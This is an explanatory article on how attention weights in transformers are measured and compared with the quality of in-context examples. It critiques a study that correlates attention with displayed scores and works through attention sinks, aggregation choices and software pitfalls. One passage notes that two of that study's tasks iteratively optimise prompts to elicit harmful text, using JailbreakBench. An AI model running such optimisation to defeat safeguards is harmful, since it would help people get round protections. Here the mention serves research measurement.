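# Attention weights as evidence of how transformers use in-context examples

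## Attention, in-context examples and example quality

A large language model continues text by computing a probability for every possible next piece of text, selecting one, appending it and repeating. Its answers to a new case of a task often improve when the prompt contains worked examples, even though its parameters don't change. This improvement is called in-context learning. Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that move information between parts of the text through a mechanism called attention. Attention gives every earlier piece of text a weight between 0 and 1, and anyone with access to the model's internals can record those weights. Each worked example occupies its own stretch of the prompt, so a researcher can add up the weight on each example and compare the total with the example's quality. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) made this comparison in five open-weight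 models in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*. They found a positive correlation and took it as evidence of how models process scored examples.

### How attention works

A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. A layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and a feedforward block, which works on each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to it:

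vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feedforward output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) explains that heads in later layers can recover information that an earlier layer wrote at a token, because the residual stream accumulates. This makes attention to examples harder to interpret. In a middle layer, the vector at the token "78" may hold much more than the number 78, including content that earlier layers copied from the sentence before it, and an attention weight on that token applies to all of this content together.

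An attention block has several heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices and attention weights. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, which originally had eight heads in each attention block. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers. One prompt therefore produces a very large number of attention weights, so "the attention on an example" has no definite value until someone chooses which heads, layers and positions to count.

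Take one head at one position, say the last token before the answer. The head multiplies the residual stream at that position by a learned matrix to get a query vector, q. With two further matrices it computes a key vector, k, and a value vector, v, for every position up to and including the current one. (The model masks later tokens, which gives them a weight of zero.) The dot product q·k measures how well a key matches the query. The head divides each dot product by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates every number and divides it by the total:

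attention weight on token j = exp(q·k_j / √d) ÷ Σ_m exp(q·k_m / √d)

The attention weights are softmax(q·k/√d). The head uses them to compute a weighted sum of the value vectors, Σ_j (weight on j) × v_j. It then multiplies this sum by an output matrix to match the width of the residual stream, and adds the result to the stream.

For example, let d = 4, so √d = 2, and let q = (1, 1, 1, 1). Three tokens have the keys (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0).

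| Token | q·k | q·k / √d | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |

If the value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 1), the weighted sum is (0.935, 0.580).

Without the division by √d, the weights would be much more lopsided, at 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the division because dot products grow with the number of entries in the vectors, d. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d. Large dot products make the softmax's gradients, which drive training, extremely small.

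The weights are also shares of a fixed total. Adding a fourth token with the same key as token 1 lowers the weight on token 1 from 0.665 to 0.399, although token 1 itself has not changed. An example can therefore lose attention because another example gained it.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes a head's query-key circuit, which determines the attention weights and so where the head gets information, from its output-value circuit, which determines what the head copies and writes. Token 3 above receives 9 per cent of the weight but supplies 29 per cent of the first entry of the output, because its value vector is long. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) points out that attention weights alone do not capture such differences. This is one reason why researchers still dispute whether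 attention weights can serve as explanations.

### Two kinds of in-context example

The older kind of in-context example is a question with its answer. The prompt lists several inputs x, each followed by its output y, and ends with a test input that has no output. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, used 16 such pairs by default. A prompt might contain 16 film reviews with sentiment labels, followed by an unlabelled review. The prompt doesn't rate the pairs or mark wrong labels, so any response to a wrong label has to come from what the model learned in training or from a conflict with the other pairs.

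The other kind of example is an earlier attempt with its score. The input stays fixed, and the prompt lists several outputs y for it, each with a score r. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used this format to search for instructions that raise a model's accuracy on reasoning problems. Their prompt listed earlier instructions with their accuracies, lowest first, such as "Let's figure it out!" with 61 and "Let's solve the problem." with 63. It ended with a request for a new instruction with as high a score as possible. At every step the model wrote eight new instructions, a scorer model measured their accuracy on training problems, and the best 20 instructions so far went into the next prompt. The prompt also contained three ordinary question-answer pairs to illustrate the task, so one prompt can hold both kinds of example.

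Yang and colleagues also ran the search without the scores, and with the instructions in descending or random order. On two tasks, with 2023 language models and three runs per setting, the search worked best when the prompt showed the scores and listed the instructions in ascending order. They suspected that instructions near the end of the prompt influence the output more. If so, this format, which Kaneko and Baldwin kept, also puts the highest-scoring example in the most influential position.

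Researchers can track attention to the quality rating of a scored attempt because the rating is a token in the text, with a key and a value like any other. Question-answer pairs have no such rating, so researchers need an external measure of quality.

### Four meanings of quality

"Quality" can refer to at least four properties of an example, and a correlation with one does not imply a correlation with the others.

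The displayed score is the number printed beside the example. It is the easiest kind of quality to manipulate, because an experimenter can swap the scores of two attempts without changing the attempts themselves. The wording around an example can have large effects. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models* (2026), researchers put a misleading answer into the prompt for each of 500 multiple-choice questions and varied only the label in front of it. Across four models, including GPT-5.5, the share of questions on which the model gave that wrong answer varied by 56 to 84 percentage points depending on the label. Models adopted the answer often when it was labeled "Instruction:" or "Reference:" and less often when it was labeled "Example:". The content was equally wrong under every label, but the finding is only suggestive for displayed scores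 because the experiment varied labels instead.

An example is correct if its answer is the right one for its question. Min and colleagues found that replacing the labels in their examples with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all of 12 models. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a larger effect from systematically flipped labels. Across eight classification tasks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 69.5 per cent with no examples, 79.3 per cent with eight correctly labelled examples and 52.8 per cent with eight whose labels had been flipped. Part of the difference between the two findings is that a random label on a two-way task is right half the time. This cannot explain the whole difference, because Min and colleagues also tested prompts in which every label was wrong, and the smaller models in that test still did better with these than with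 no examples. The effect of correctness seems to depend on the model and the task, so a study that relies on it should measure it.

A wrongly labelled example can help because it still identifies the task. It shows what the inputs look like, which answers are allowed and how to write them. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points in models that predict the label directly from the input.

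Usefulness, finally, is what happens to the output when the example goes missing. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, define it through the error rate on a set of test questions:

usefulness of example i = error without example i − error with example i

A positive value means that the example helps, and a negative value means that it harms. Ferrando and colleagues describe a related measure for single tokens, the change in the output's probability when the token is removed. Anyone who keeps only the size of that change will rank a harmful example as highly as a helpful one. Usefulness also depends on the test questions and on the other examples in the prompt. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, object that removing one part at a time treats the parts as independent. If a prompt contains two near-identical examples,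 removing either one has little effect because the other is still there, so both look useless.

Qiu and colleagues designed their definition to separate usefulness from correctness. They took prompts with 32 labelled sentences from a sentiment dataset and replaced some with edited sentences, updating the labels so that every example remained correct. "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", labelled positive, became "I can't say …", labelled negative. Accuracy on unedited test sentences fell across model families and sizes, in some cases below the accuracy with no examples. They attribute this to the many negated sentences, which shift the model towards reversing the apparent sentiment, even in plain sentences where the reversal is wrong.

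All four meanings can give different results within one short prompt. Suppose a prompt contains three labelled reviews, each with a printed rating, followed by the test question "The music is lovely", for which the right answer is "positive". The ratings and probabilities below are invented. With all three examples, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.80. The last column uses the change in that probability as a stand-in for the change in error.

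| Example | Displayed score | Correct? | Identifies the task? | Probability of right answer without it | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "A warm and funny film" → positive | 40 | Yes | Clearly | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| B: "I can't say this film is wonderful" → negative | 95 | Yes | Less clearly | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| C: "A dull, lifeless plot" → positive | 70 | No | Clearly, apart from the wrong label | 0.78 | +0.02 |

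Now suppose the attention mass, the total weight on all tokens of an example, is 0.10 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.20 for C. The Spearman correlation ρ, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, is 1 between attention mass and displayed score but −1 between attention mass and usefulness. Whether the model "attends to better examples" therefore depends on whether "better" means a higher displayed score or greater usefulness. When the displayed score equals the measured quality of the attempt, the rankings by score and by usefulness coincide, and observation alone cannot show which one the attention follows.

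### Tracking, use and mediation

A correlation between attention and example quality may be evidence for three claims of increasing strength. The first, tracking, is that attention mass rises with example quality, however the researcher defines quality. This claim is only about the model's internals, and observation can support it if the correlation holds after controlling for other things that draw attention, such as an example's position and length.

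The claim of use is that an example's quality changes the model's output. Attention data alone cannot establish this, because what a head adds to the residual stream may have no effect in later layers. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components remove information that others have written there. To test for use, a researcher has to change the quality of one example, keep the rest of the prompt fixed and check whether the answers change. Yang and colleagues ran a rough test of this kind by comparing searches with and without scores, but they did not measure attention. A study can therefore find either use or tracking without the other.

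Mediation is the causal claim that a difference in attention produces the change in output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also treats claims about circuits, meaning sets of connected components inside a model, as causal, because they propose that particular components mediate an output. In a transformer, only attention moves information between positions, so by construction whatever an example contributes to the answer passes through some attention head. Mediation further requires that the weights differ with example quality and that this difference produces the effect.

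The three-token case shows how tracking and use could both hold while mediation fails. Suppose token 1 is a displayed score and an experimenter raises it. The higher score may change the token's key and so increase its attention weight of 0.665, as mediation requires. Or it may change only the token's value vector, say from (1, 0) to (2, 0), which moves the head's output from (0.935, 0.580) to (1.600, 0.580) with every attention weight unchanged. If other heads meanwhile gave more weight to higher scores without influencing the answer, the study would show attention correlating with the score and the output changing, even though the attention did not cause the change. To separate these routes, a researcher has to intervene inside the model by holding the weights at their old values while the score changes, or by changing the weights while the score stays fixed, and then measure how much of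 the effect on the output remains.

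## Measuring how much attention each example gets

To compare attention with example quality, a researcher has to reduce a model's many attention weights to one number per example. Different reasonable methods of doing this can rank the same examples in opposite orders.

### From attention weights to one number

The researcher starts with the text exactly as the model receives it, after the tokenizer has split it and any chat template has added its markers, and records which token positions belong to each example. This requires deciding what counts as part of an example. In the prompts of Kaneko and Baldwin, an earlier attempt consists of the label "text:", the output, the label "score:" and a number. They compute the mean weight on all tokens of the output, but do not say whether these include the number. This matters because their theory treats an output and its score as one combined token,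 in which the score sets the attention weight and the output supplies the content. In a real prompt these are separate tokens, and a head could attend strongly to the number and hardly at all to the text. It is safest to record the weights on the output and the score separately and add them up later if needed.

The researcher then runs the model and records its attention weights. Each head's weights form a matrix with a row for each attending token and a column for each token attended to. Only the rows that produce the output matter, starting with the row for the last prompt token, which produces the first generated token. If the answer is a single token and a study keeps only the rows at generated positions, it measures attention after the model has already produced the answer.

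Including rows from the rest of the prompt would distort the comparison between examples. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) measured the attention that a single word, such as "bank", receives from all the tokens after it. They describe this quantity as a mean, but their equation is a sum. The difference hardly matters for studying how attention changes from layer to layer, which was their purpose, but it would matter for comparing examples. If eight examples of 50 tokens precede a 50-token question, 400 tokens follow the first example and 50 follow the last. If all weights were equal, a sum over all later rows would give the first example eight times as much attention as the last. A mean would not solve the problem, because early rows divide their total among fewer tokens and so give each one more.

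With the spans and rows fixed, the attention mass of example i is:

M_i = Σ_(l,h) c_lh × (1/|T|) × Σ_(t in T) (1/n_i^g) × Σ_(j in S_i) A_lh(t, j)

Here A_lh(t, j) is the weight that head h in layer l gives to token j from position t. S_i is the set of tokens in example i, n_i is their number, and T is the set of rows. Setting g to 0 gives the sum over the example's tokens, and setting it to 1 gives the mean. The coefficients c_lh sum to 1 and determine how much each head counts. Taking a mean over heads and layers makes them all equal, and selecting a single head sets all the others to zero.

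### Sum or mean over an example's tokens

Suppose example A has 40 tokens and a total attention mass of 0.20, while example B has 10 tokens and a total of 0.10. A ranks first by total mass, but B ranks first by mean mass per token, with 0.010 against 0.005 for A.

The sum measures how much of a head's attention goes to an example, and the mean measures how much an average token in it receives. Both can depend on length. If a head spreads its attention evenly over the prompt, the sum grows with the length of the example and the mean stays the same. If a head attends to only one token per example, such as the score, the sum stays the same and the mean falls as the example gets longer. A head that gave 0.10 to the score in both A and B would have a mean of 0.0025 on A and 0.010 on B, a fourfold difference due entirely to length. Most heads probably fall between these two cases, so a study should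 report both figures. If a correlation appears with only one of them, it may be due to example length.

### Attention sinks

In many transformers, much of the attention goes to a token that contributes little content, usually the first. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, measured this in models they had trained. In the standard architecture, the first token received 46.7 per cent of the attention on average across layers, and 83 per cent in layer 21. They cite earlier work that attributes these attention sinks to the softmax, which fixes the total of a head's attention weights, so the head must distribute the same amount of attention even when nothing in the prompt is relevant to it.

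If the case of A and B also includes a sink with a weight of 0.60, and the test question and other tokens receive 0.10 in total, the total mass on all examples is 0.30. A researcher can renormalise to remove the sink from the comparison, by dividing each example's mass by this total.

| Measure | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.20 | 0.10 | A |
| Mean per token | 0.005 | 0.010 | B |
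| Sum, renormalised | 0.667 | 0.333 | A |
| Mean per token, renormalised | 0.333 | 0.667 | B |
| Sum, if the sink is A's first token | 0.80 | 0.10 | A |
| Mean per token, if the sink is A's first token | 0.020 | 0.010 | A |

Renormalising cannot change the ranking within one row of one head, because it divides both masses by the same number, but it does change comparisons between prompts. If the sink took 0.80 in another prompt and left 0.10 for A and 0.05 for B, both raw masses would halve, although A would still receive twice as much attention as B. The size of the sink does not matter if the study computes a correlation within each prompt, but it adds noise if the study pools examples from many prompts.

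Renormalising can also change the ranking when the researcher averages over heads. Suppose a second head has a sink of 0.95 and gives 0.005 to A and 0.030 to B. Averaged over the two heads, the raw masses are 0.1025 for A and 0.065 for B, so A ranks first. If the researcher renormalises within each head and then averages, A gets 0.405 and B gets 0.595, because the second head now counts as much as the first even though it gives the examples only 3.5 per cent of its attention. Averaging first and renormalising afterwards avoids this and keeps A ahead, at 0.612. In either case the study should also report the total mass on the examples, since renormalised figures look the same whether that total is 0.30 or 0.003.

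The last two rows of the table show a worse problem, which renormalising does not fix. Many models place a start marker before the text, and this marker usually becomes the sink. If a prompt lacks the marker and begins with an example, the sink is likely to be that example's first token. Example A then ranks first by either measure for a reason unrelated to its content. Researchers can find such a sink by plotting the average weight at each token position, and can then leave that token out.

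Qiu, Wang and colleagues removed most of the sink by changing the architecture. In their model, each head multiplies its weighted sum of value vectors by a gate, one or more numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current position. A gate near zero suppresses the head's output when it isn't useful, so the head no longer has to direct its attention to a sink. The first token's share of attention fell to 4.8 per cent on average and to 4 per cent in layer 21.

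Raw masses are therefore not comparable between models with and without gates. The share left for all other tokens rose from 53.3 to 95.2 per cent, a factor of about 1.8, so examples could receive much more attention without the model responding to them any differently. The weights are also weaker evidence of what a gated head writes. Other things being equal, a mass of 0.30 in a head whose gate is 0.1 contributes as much as a mass of 0.03 in a head whose gate is fully open. If each head has a single gate, one of the variants tested, gating does not change the ranking of examples within a head. An average over heads should arguably count each head in proportion to its gate, a step towards measures that also account for the value vectors.

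### Combining tokens, heads and layers

For a one-word label, the obvious row to use is the one that produces the label. For longer outputs, a study can use the row for the first generated token or average the rows for all of them, and this choice can change which example ranks first. Suppose the first row gives example A 0.20 and example B 0.10, and each of the next nine gives A 0.05 and B 0.08. A ranks first in the first row, but B ranks first in the average over all ten, with 0.082 to A's 0.065. Later rows also tend to give less attention to every example, because attention is also divided among the tokens generated so far. If the model copies words from an example, attention to that example may reflect the copying.

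Kaneko and Baldwin average attention over "generated tokens" without saying which ones. Two of their five models are "Think" versions of Olmo 3, which write out their reasoning before answering, so most of the generated tokens may belong to the reasoning. On two of their four tasks, they computed changes in the output's probability over the final answer only, so the attention and probability measurements may cover different parts of the text.

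Averaging over all heads and layers prevents the researcher from picking a favourable head, but it dilutes the contribution of any few heads. If one head out of 1,024 moves half of its attention to an example, the overall mean rises by only 0.0005. Taking the maximum over heads has the opposite weakness, because a single head can determine the result. Suppose four heads each give example A 0.10, while three give example B 0.02 and the fourth gives it 0.22. The mean ranks A first, at 0.10 against 0.07, but the maximum ranks B first, at 0.22 against 0.10.

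In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) compared models fine-tuned with eight relevant documents in the prompt to models fine-tuned on questions and answers alone. For each head, they summed the attention weights on all document tokens and averaged the sum over the answer tokens and test questions. They reported the highest value among the heads in each layer, because earlier work had found that a few specialised heads do much of the retrieval from context. In Qwen3-1.7B, the models trained with documents gave more attention to them, mainly in the middle layers.

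The measure treats all the documents as one block. A researcher who applies it to separate examples should select one head per layer and use it for every example. Otherwise, example A's maximum may come from one head and example B's from another, and the two attention masses would then not be shares of the same total. The highest of 32 noisy values is also likely to be high partly by chance, so the researcher should select the head on one set of prompts and measure its attention on another.

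Even the number of heads can be ambiguous. In many current models, several heads share the same keys and values but have their own queries, and so their own attention weights. One model that Qiu, Wang and colleagues trained has 32 query heads per layer but only four key-value heads. Kaneko and Baldwin count 256 heads in the 32 layers of Llama-3 8B, or eight per layer, which is the model's number of key-value heads. It has 32 query heads per layer, so to repeat their analysis of individual heads, we would need to know how they combined the four query heads that share each key-value head.

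An older measure compares two parts of the prompt directly. Yousefi, Betthauser and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-2 70B and Vicuna 13B short reading-comprehension questions that contained both relevant and distracting sentences. Their attention ratio divides the mean weight per token on one part by the mean weight per token on another:

attention ratio = mean weight on tokens of s ÷ mean weight on tokens of t

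If the response is the attending text, s is the relevant sentence and t is a distracting one, a ratio above 1 means that the response attends more to s than to t. They report that when they added worked examples to the prompt, both the models' answers and their attention to relevant content improved. Anyone who reuses the formula should check which argument is the attending text. In one illustration, they take the prompt as the first argument and the response as s. If the first argument is the attending text, that ratio is zero, because the prompt's tokens cannot attend to the response that comes after them.

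In the case above, the ratio of B to A is 2, with or without the sink. But the ratio, like the mean, depends on length, and it becomes unstable when t receives almost no attention. It also needs a reference when there are more than two examples, since eight examples form 28 pairs.

| Source | Attending tokens | Over the tokens attended to | Over heads | Over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaneko and Baldwin | Generated tokens | Mean | Mean | Mean, and also layer by layer |
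| Uzunoglu and colleagues | Answer tokens | Sum | Maximum | Separate |
| Yousefi and colleagues | Response tokens | Ratio of two means | Mean or maximum | Separate |
| Lepori and colleagues | All later tokens | One token only | Mean in the text, sum in the equation | Separate |

These measures differ in almost every design choice, so their values cannot be compared across studies. A finding is more convincing if it still holds when attention is averaged instead of summed, and when only a few selected heads are used instead of all of them.

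### Getting the weights out of the software

Many researchers run open-weight models with Hugging Face's Transformers software library. *Attention backends*, from Hugging Face, describes several interchangeable routines for computing attention. They perform the same calculation, but only the basic routine, "eager", builds the full matrix of weights in memory. Hugging Face's *Attention Interface* describes eager as a simple matrix multiplication. FlashAttention, a faster routine, processes the matrix in small blocks and doesn't keep the weights. The default is SDPA, PyTorch's built-in routine, which automatically chooses a fast method.

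A request for attention weights can therefore fail. *Add support for sdpa (#28802)*, an older change to the library, added a note that SDPA could not return the weights and that the library would switch to eager attention with a warning. Other versions stop with an error. The simplest solution is to select eager attention when loading the model.

This can cause a new problem for researchers who supply their own attention mask, for instance to hide an example. SDPA accepts a mask of true and false values, but eager accepts only numbers, which it adds to the scaled dot products before the softmax. Adding zero leaves a token visible, and adding minus infinity hides it. Padding masks instead use 1 for visible and 0 for hidden. A mask that follows this convention hides nothing in eager, because adding 1 only multiplies a token's exponential by 2.7. Researchers can catch most such errors by checking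 that every row adds up to 1, apart from rounding, and that every weight on a later token is zero.

Storage is the other practical limit. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, the full attention matrices at 2 bytes per weight take 32 × 32 × 2,000 × 2,000 × 2 bytes, or about 8.2 GB. The rows for 200 generated tokens take about 0.9 GB.

The library's standard functions don't make this saving automatically. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* lists attention weights among the outputs the library can return at each generation step. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the result has one element per generated token, divided by layer. The first element covers the whole prompt, so it still contains the 8.2 GB. Its last row produces the first generated token.

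Yousefi and colleagues instead fed the prompt and the finished response back into the model together. This lets researchers measure attention for a fixed response, including one the model did not write. But a single pass returns a square matrix for every head, as Hugging Face notes, and with 2,200 tokens these matrices take 9.9 GB.

A researcher can save memory in two ways. The first is to process all but the last token of the prompt with a fast routine, keep the resulting keys and values, and switch to the eager routine for the rest. The library can make this switch without reloading the model. The second is to write a custom attention function that adds up the weights on each example within a layer and discards the matrix before the next layer begins. For eight examples, 200 rows and 1,024 heads, the sums take only 3.3 MB. Hugging Face warns that a custom function also needs a matching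 mask function. Without one, the library passes no mask, and tokens may attend to text that comes after them.

### Layers that cannot attend to every example

Averaging attention over layers is valid only if every layer could have attended to every example. Some models from 2025 and 2026 don't meet this condition, because they combine ordinary attention layers with layers that use less compute but can't attend to every example.

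In a sliding-window layer, each token gives zero weight to tokens more than a fixed distance before it. Suppose a prompt contains eight attempts of 250 tokens each, and three quarters of the layers have a window of 500 tokens. At the end of the prompt, these layers can attend only to the last two attempts. If every layer gives 0.10 to each attempt it can attend to, the last attempt averages 0.10 over all layers and the first averages 0.025. In Kaneko and Baldwin's format, the attempts appear in ascending order of score, so this average would correlate positively with the score even if no head responded to the score. The window also moves forward as the model writes, and after 500 generated tokens it contains none of the attempts. A study of such a model should analyse the full-attention layers separately.

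Chunked layers divide the text into blocks of fixed size and confine attention to the current block, so whether an example can receive any weight depends on where the block boundaries fall. Sparse layers select a limited number of earlier tokens. If the selection depends on the content, a zero weight is informative, and the researcher can count how often the layer selects tokens from each example. A zero weight does not prove in any of these cases that an example had no influence, because other layers may have copied information from it to tokens within reach.

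Linear attention is harder to measure because it has no softmax. In the simple form that Kaneko and Baldwin use for part of their theory, the weight on a value vector is the dot product q·k. The three tokens in the earlier worked case would have linear weights of 4, 2 and 0, and a token with the key (−1, −1, 0, 0) would have a weight of −2. These weights have no fixed total, and positive and negative ones can cancel within an example, so there is no share of attention to report.

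Linear attention layers usually don't compute attention weights. The weighted sum Σ_j v_j (k_j·q) equals (Σ_j v_j k_jᵀ) q, so the layer can keep the matrix in brackets as a running summary of the text and multiply it by each new query. In the simplest version, a researcher can still compute each token's dot product from its key and the query. Many recent variants also fade or overwrite parts of the summary, which makes an example's contribution depend on everything that follows it. If only a quarter of a model's layers use softmax attention, attention mass describes only those layers, so a study should report the fraction with its results.

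## Correlating attention with example quality

A researcher can rank the examples in a prompt by attention mass and by quality, then calculate how well the two rankings agree. Kaneko and Baldwin did this with prompts whose examples were earlier attempts shown with their scores.

### Eight scored attempts per input

The model under study wrote eight outputs for each input. Kaneko and Baldwin scored them and put all eight into a new prompt with their scores, followed by an instruction to write a higher-scoring output. Two of their four tasks aim to improve performance on DROP, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. The other two, HH-RLHF and JailbreakBench, score prompts by whether they elicit harmful text from a model. Except in control runs, the score displayed with each output matches its measured performance.

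Kaneko and Baldwin correlated the score with two quantities. One is the attention that each attempt receives from the generated tokens. The other is the change in the attempt's own log-probability when the scored attempts are in the prompt. For attempt y_i, input x and scored attempts C, this change is:

Δ log p(y_i) = log p(y_i | x, C) − log p(y_i | x)

If the prompt raises the probability of an attempt from 0.001 to 0.02, the log probability rises by log 20, or about 3.0. A positive correlation means the probability of repeating an attempt rises more for high-scoring attempts than for low-scoring ones, but it does not show that the model's new outputs are better.

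### How a score could set an attention weight

Kaneko and Baldwin expected attention to follow the score because they could construct a head in which it does. Each combined token's vector contains an embedding y (a list of numbers that represents the output), with the score r as the last entry. The key and query matrices keep only this last entry and set the rest to zero. If the attending token's last entry is 1, then q·k_i = r_i. The value matrix keeps y and drops the score.

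With linear attention, which uses q·k itself as the weight, the head adds (η/N) Σ_i r_i y_i to the residual stream, where N is the number of attempts and η is a constant. With softmax attention, the weights become:

weight on attempt i = exp(r_i / τ) ÷ Σ_m exp(r_m / τ)

The temperature τ comes from the division by √d. Suppose that three attempts score 60, 70 and 80 and that τ is 10.

| Score | Weight relative to the lowest, linear | Softmax weight | Softmax weight if the scores are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 |
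|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 0.330 |
| 70 | 1.17 | 0.245 | 0.333 |
| 80 | 1.33 | 0.665 | 0.337 |

Attention rises with the score in every column, so the rank correlation is always 1. But the best attempt gets seven times as much softmax attention as the worst on one scale and only 2 per cent more on the other. Rank correlation doesn't measure how much attention rises with the score, so a study should also report the ratio of attention on the best attempt to attention on the worst.

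The "policy gradient" in the paper's title refers to REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the log-probability of each output in proportion to its score minus a baseline, such as the mean score. For scores of 60, 70 and 80, the differences from the mean are −10, 0 and 10, so REINFORCE moves the model towards the best output and away from the worst. Kaneko and Baldwin prove that linear attention can add exactly this update to the residual stream if the prompt contains centred scores and the output matrix is the identity. Their experiments use raw scores and models with softmax attention. Softmax weights are never negative, so in the construction even the worst attempt pulls the output towards itself. They therefore claim only a structural analogy in the general case.

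The construction proves that attention can weight examples by score. It does not prove that training produces such heads, and Kaneko and Baldwin say they do not claim that trained models use these matrices. Their real prompts also differ from the construction in a way that affects the measurement, because each score comes after the text of its attempt. A token's vector can't depend on later tokens, so the keys of the text can't depend on the score. If attention mass covers only the text, an attempt's score can raise that attempt's attention mass only through the query. For instance, earlier layers could copy the scores to the end of the prompt, and a later head could form a query that matches the position of the best attempt. The score can act directly through the attempt's keys, as in the construction, only if attention mass includes the score itself.

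### The results

Both correlations were positive in all five models.

| Model | Layers | Score and log-probability change, range over four tasks | Score and attention, average | Score and attention, best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 32 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3 70B | 80 | 0.65–0.74 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 32 | 0.48–0.57 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 64 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
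| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 0.44–0.52 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

Kaneko and Baldwin report p < 0.01 for everything here except the best-layer values, for which they give no significance level. The best layers are late in every model.

The five models rank in the same order in each column of correlations. We would expect this if attention carries the effect of the score, but also if larger models do both things more reliably.

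The two correlations don't imply that attention and log-probability change are themselves correlated. If the score has a correlation of a with one quantity and b with the other, the correlation between those quantities can be anywhere in the range ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)). For Llama-3 8B, a is 0.31 and b averages 0.56 over the tasks, so the range is from −0.61 to 0.96. The attempts that gain the most attention could in principle tend to be the ones whose probability rises least. Researchers who have both measurements should calculate this third correlation directly.

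Kaneko and Baldwin also varied the number of attempts from 2 to 32. The average size of the log-probability change fell roughly as 1/N, which matches the factor η/N in the linear construction, and the correlation with the score stayed about the same. The 1/N decline is weak evidence for the construction because softmax weights add up to 1, so the average weight on N attempts falls at the same rate whatever determines the weights.

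On DROP, they rewrote the same scores in five formats. The last column gives the improvement in F1, the task's accuracy measure, after ten rounds, with each round's scored outputs used as examples for the next.

| Format | Score and log-probability change | Score and attention | Gain in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal ("0.82") | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Percentage ("82%") | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Fraction ("82/100") | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
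| Points ("82 points") | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Words ("eighty-two percent") | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

These figures are averages over the five models. The correlation with attention is clearly positive even when the scores are written in words, so it does not depend on digits. Kaneko and Baldwin suggest that converting words to values introduces noise. They give no confidence intervals, and the gaps of 0.01 to 0.04 between the numeric formats may be due to chance. The best test would be a paired comparison, which takes the difference between two formats' correlations for each prompt and checks whether the mean difference is distinguishable from zero.

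### Spearman's correlation with eight examples

To see how strong a correlation of 0.31 or 0.71 is, it helps to work through a single prompt. Spearman's correlation ranks the attempts by score and by attention and takes the difference d between the two ranks of each attempt. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Spearman coefficient of rank correlation* gives the formula:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

With eight attempts, n(n² − 1) is 504. The next table shows two invented prompts.

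| Rank by score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Σd² | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by attention, first prompt | 5 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 4 | | |
| d² | 16 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 58 | 0.31 |
| Rank by attention, second prompt | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 6 | | |
| d² | 0 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 24 | 0.71 |

In the first prompt, ρ is 0.31 even though the worst attempt receives more attention than the best one. Eight attempts form 28 pairs. The higher-scoring attempt gets more attention in 17 pairs in the first prompt and 22 in the second, compared with the 14 expected by chance.

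If attention is unrelated to score, ρ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/(n − 1). For eight attempts, the standard deviation is 0.38, so a single prompt provides very little evidence. *Critical values for Spearman's rank correlation coefficient* gives two-sided thresholds of 0.738 at the 5 per cent level and 0.881 at the 1 per cent level. *Probabilities of the Spearman Correlation* gives a probability of 0.023 for a value of 0.738 or more, which doubles to 0.046 when values of −0.738 or less are included. On one prompt, even the best-layer value for Llama-3 70B, 0.71, would not be significant at the 5 per cent level.

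These thresholds assume that every ordering of the attempts is equally likely when there is no relation. MathWorld's *Spearman Rank Correlation Coefficient* describes how such an assumption fails badly for random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. The correlation between two independent random walks does not converge to zero as they get longer, and the usual test eventually almost always gives a significant result. Kaneko and Baldwin order the attempts by ascending score, so any trend in attention along the prompt would likewise produce a correlation.

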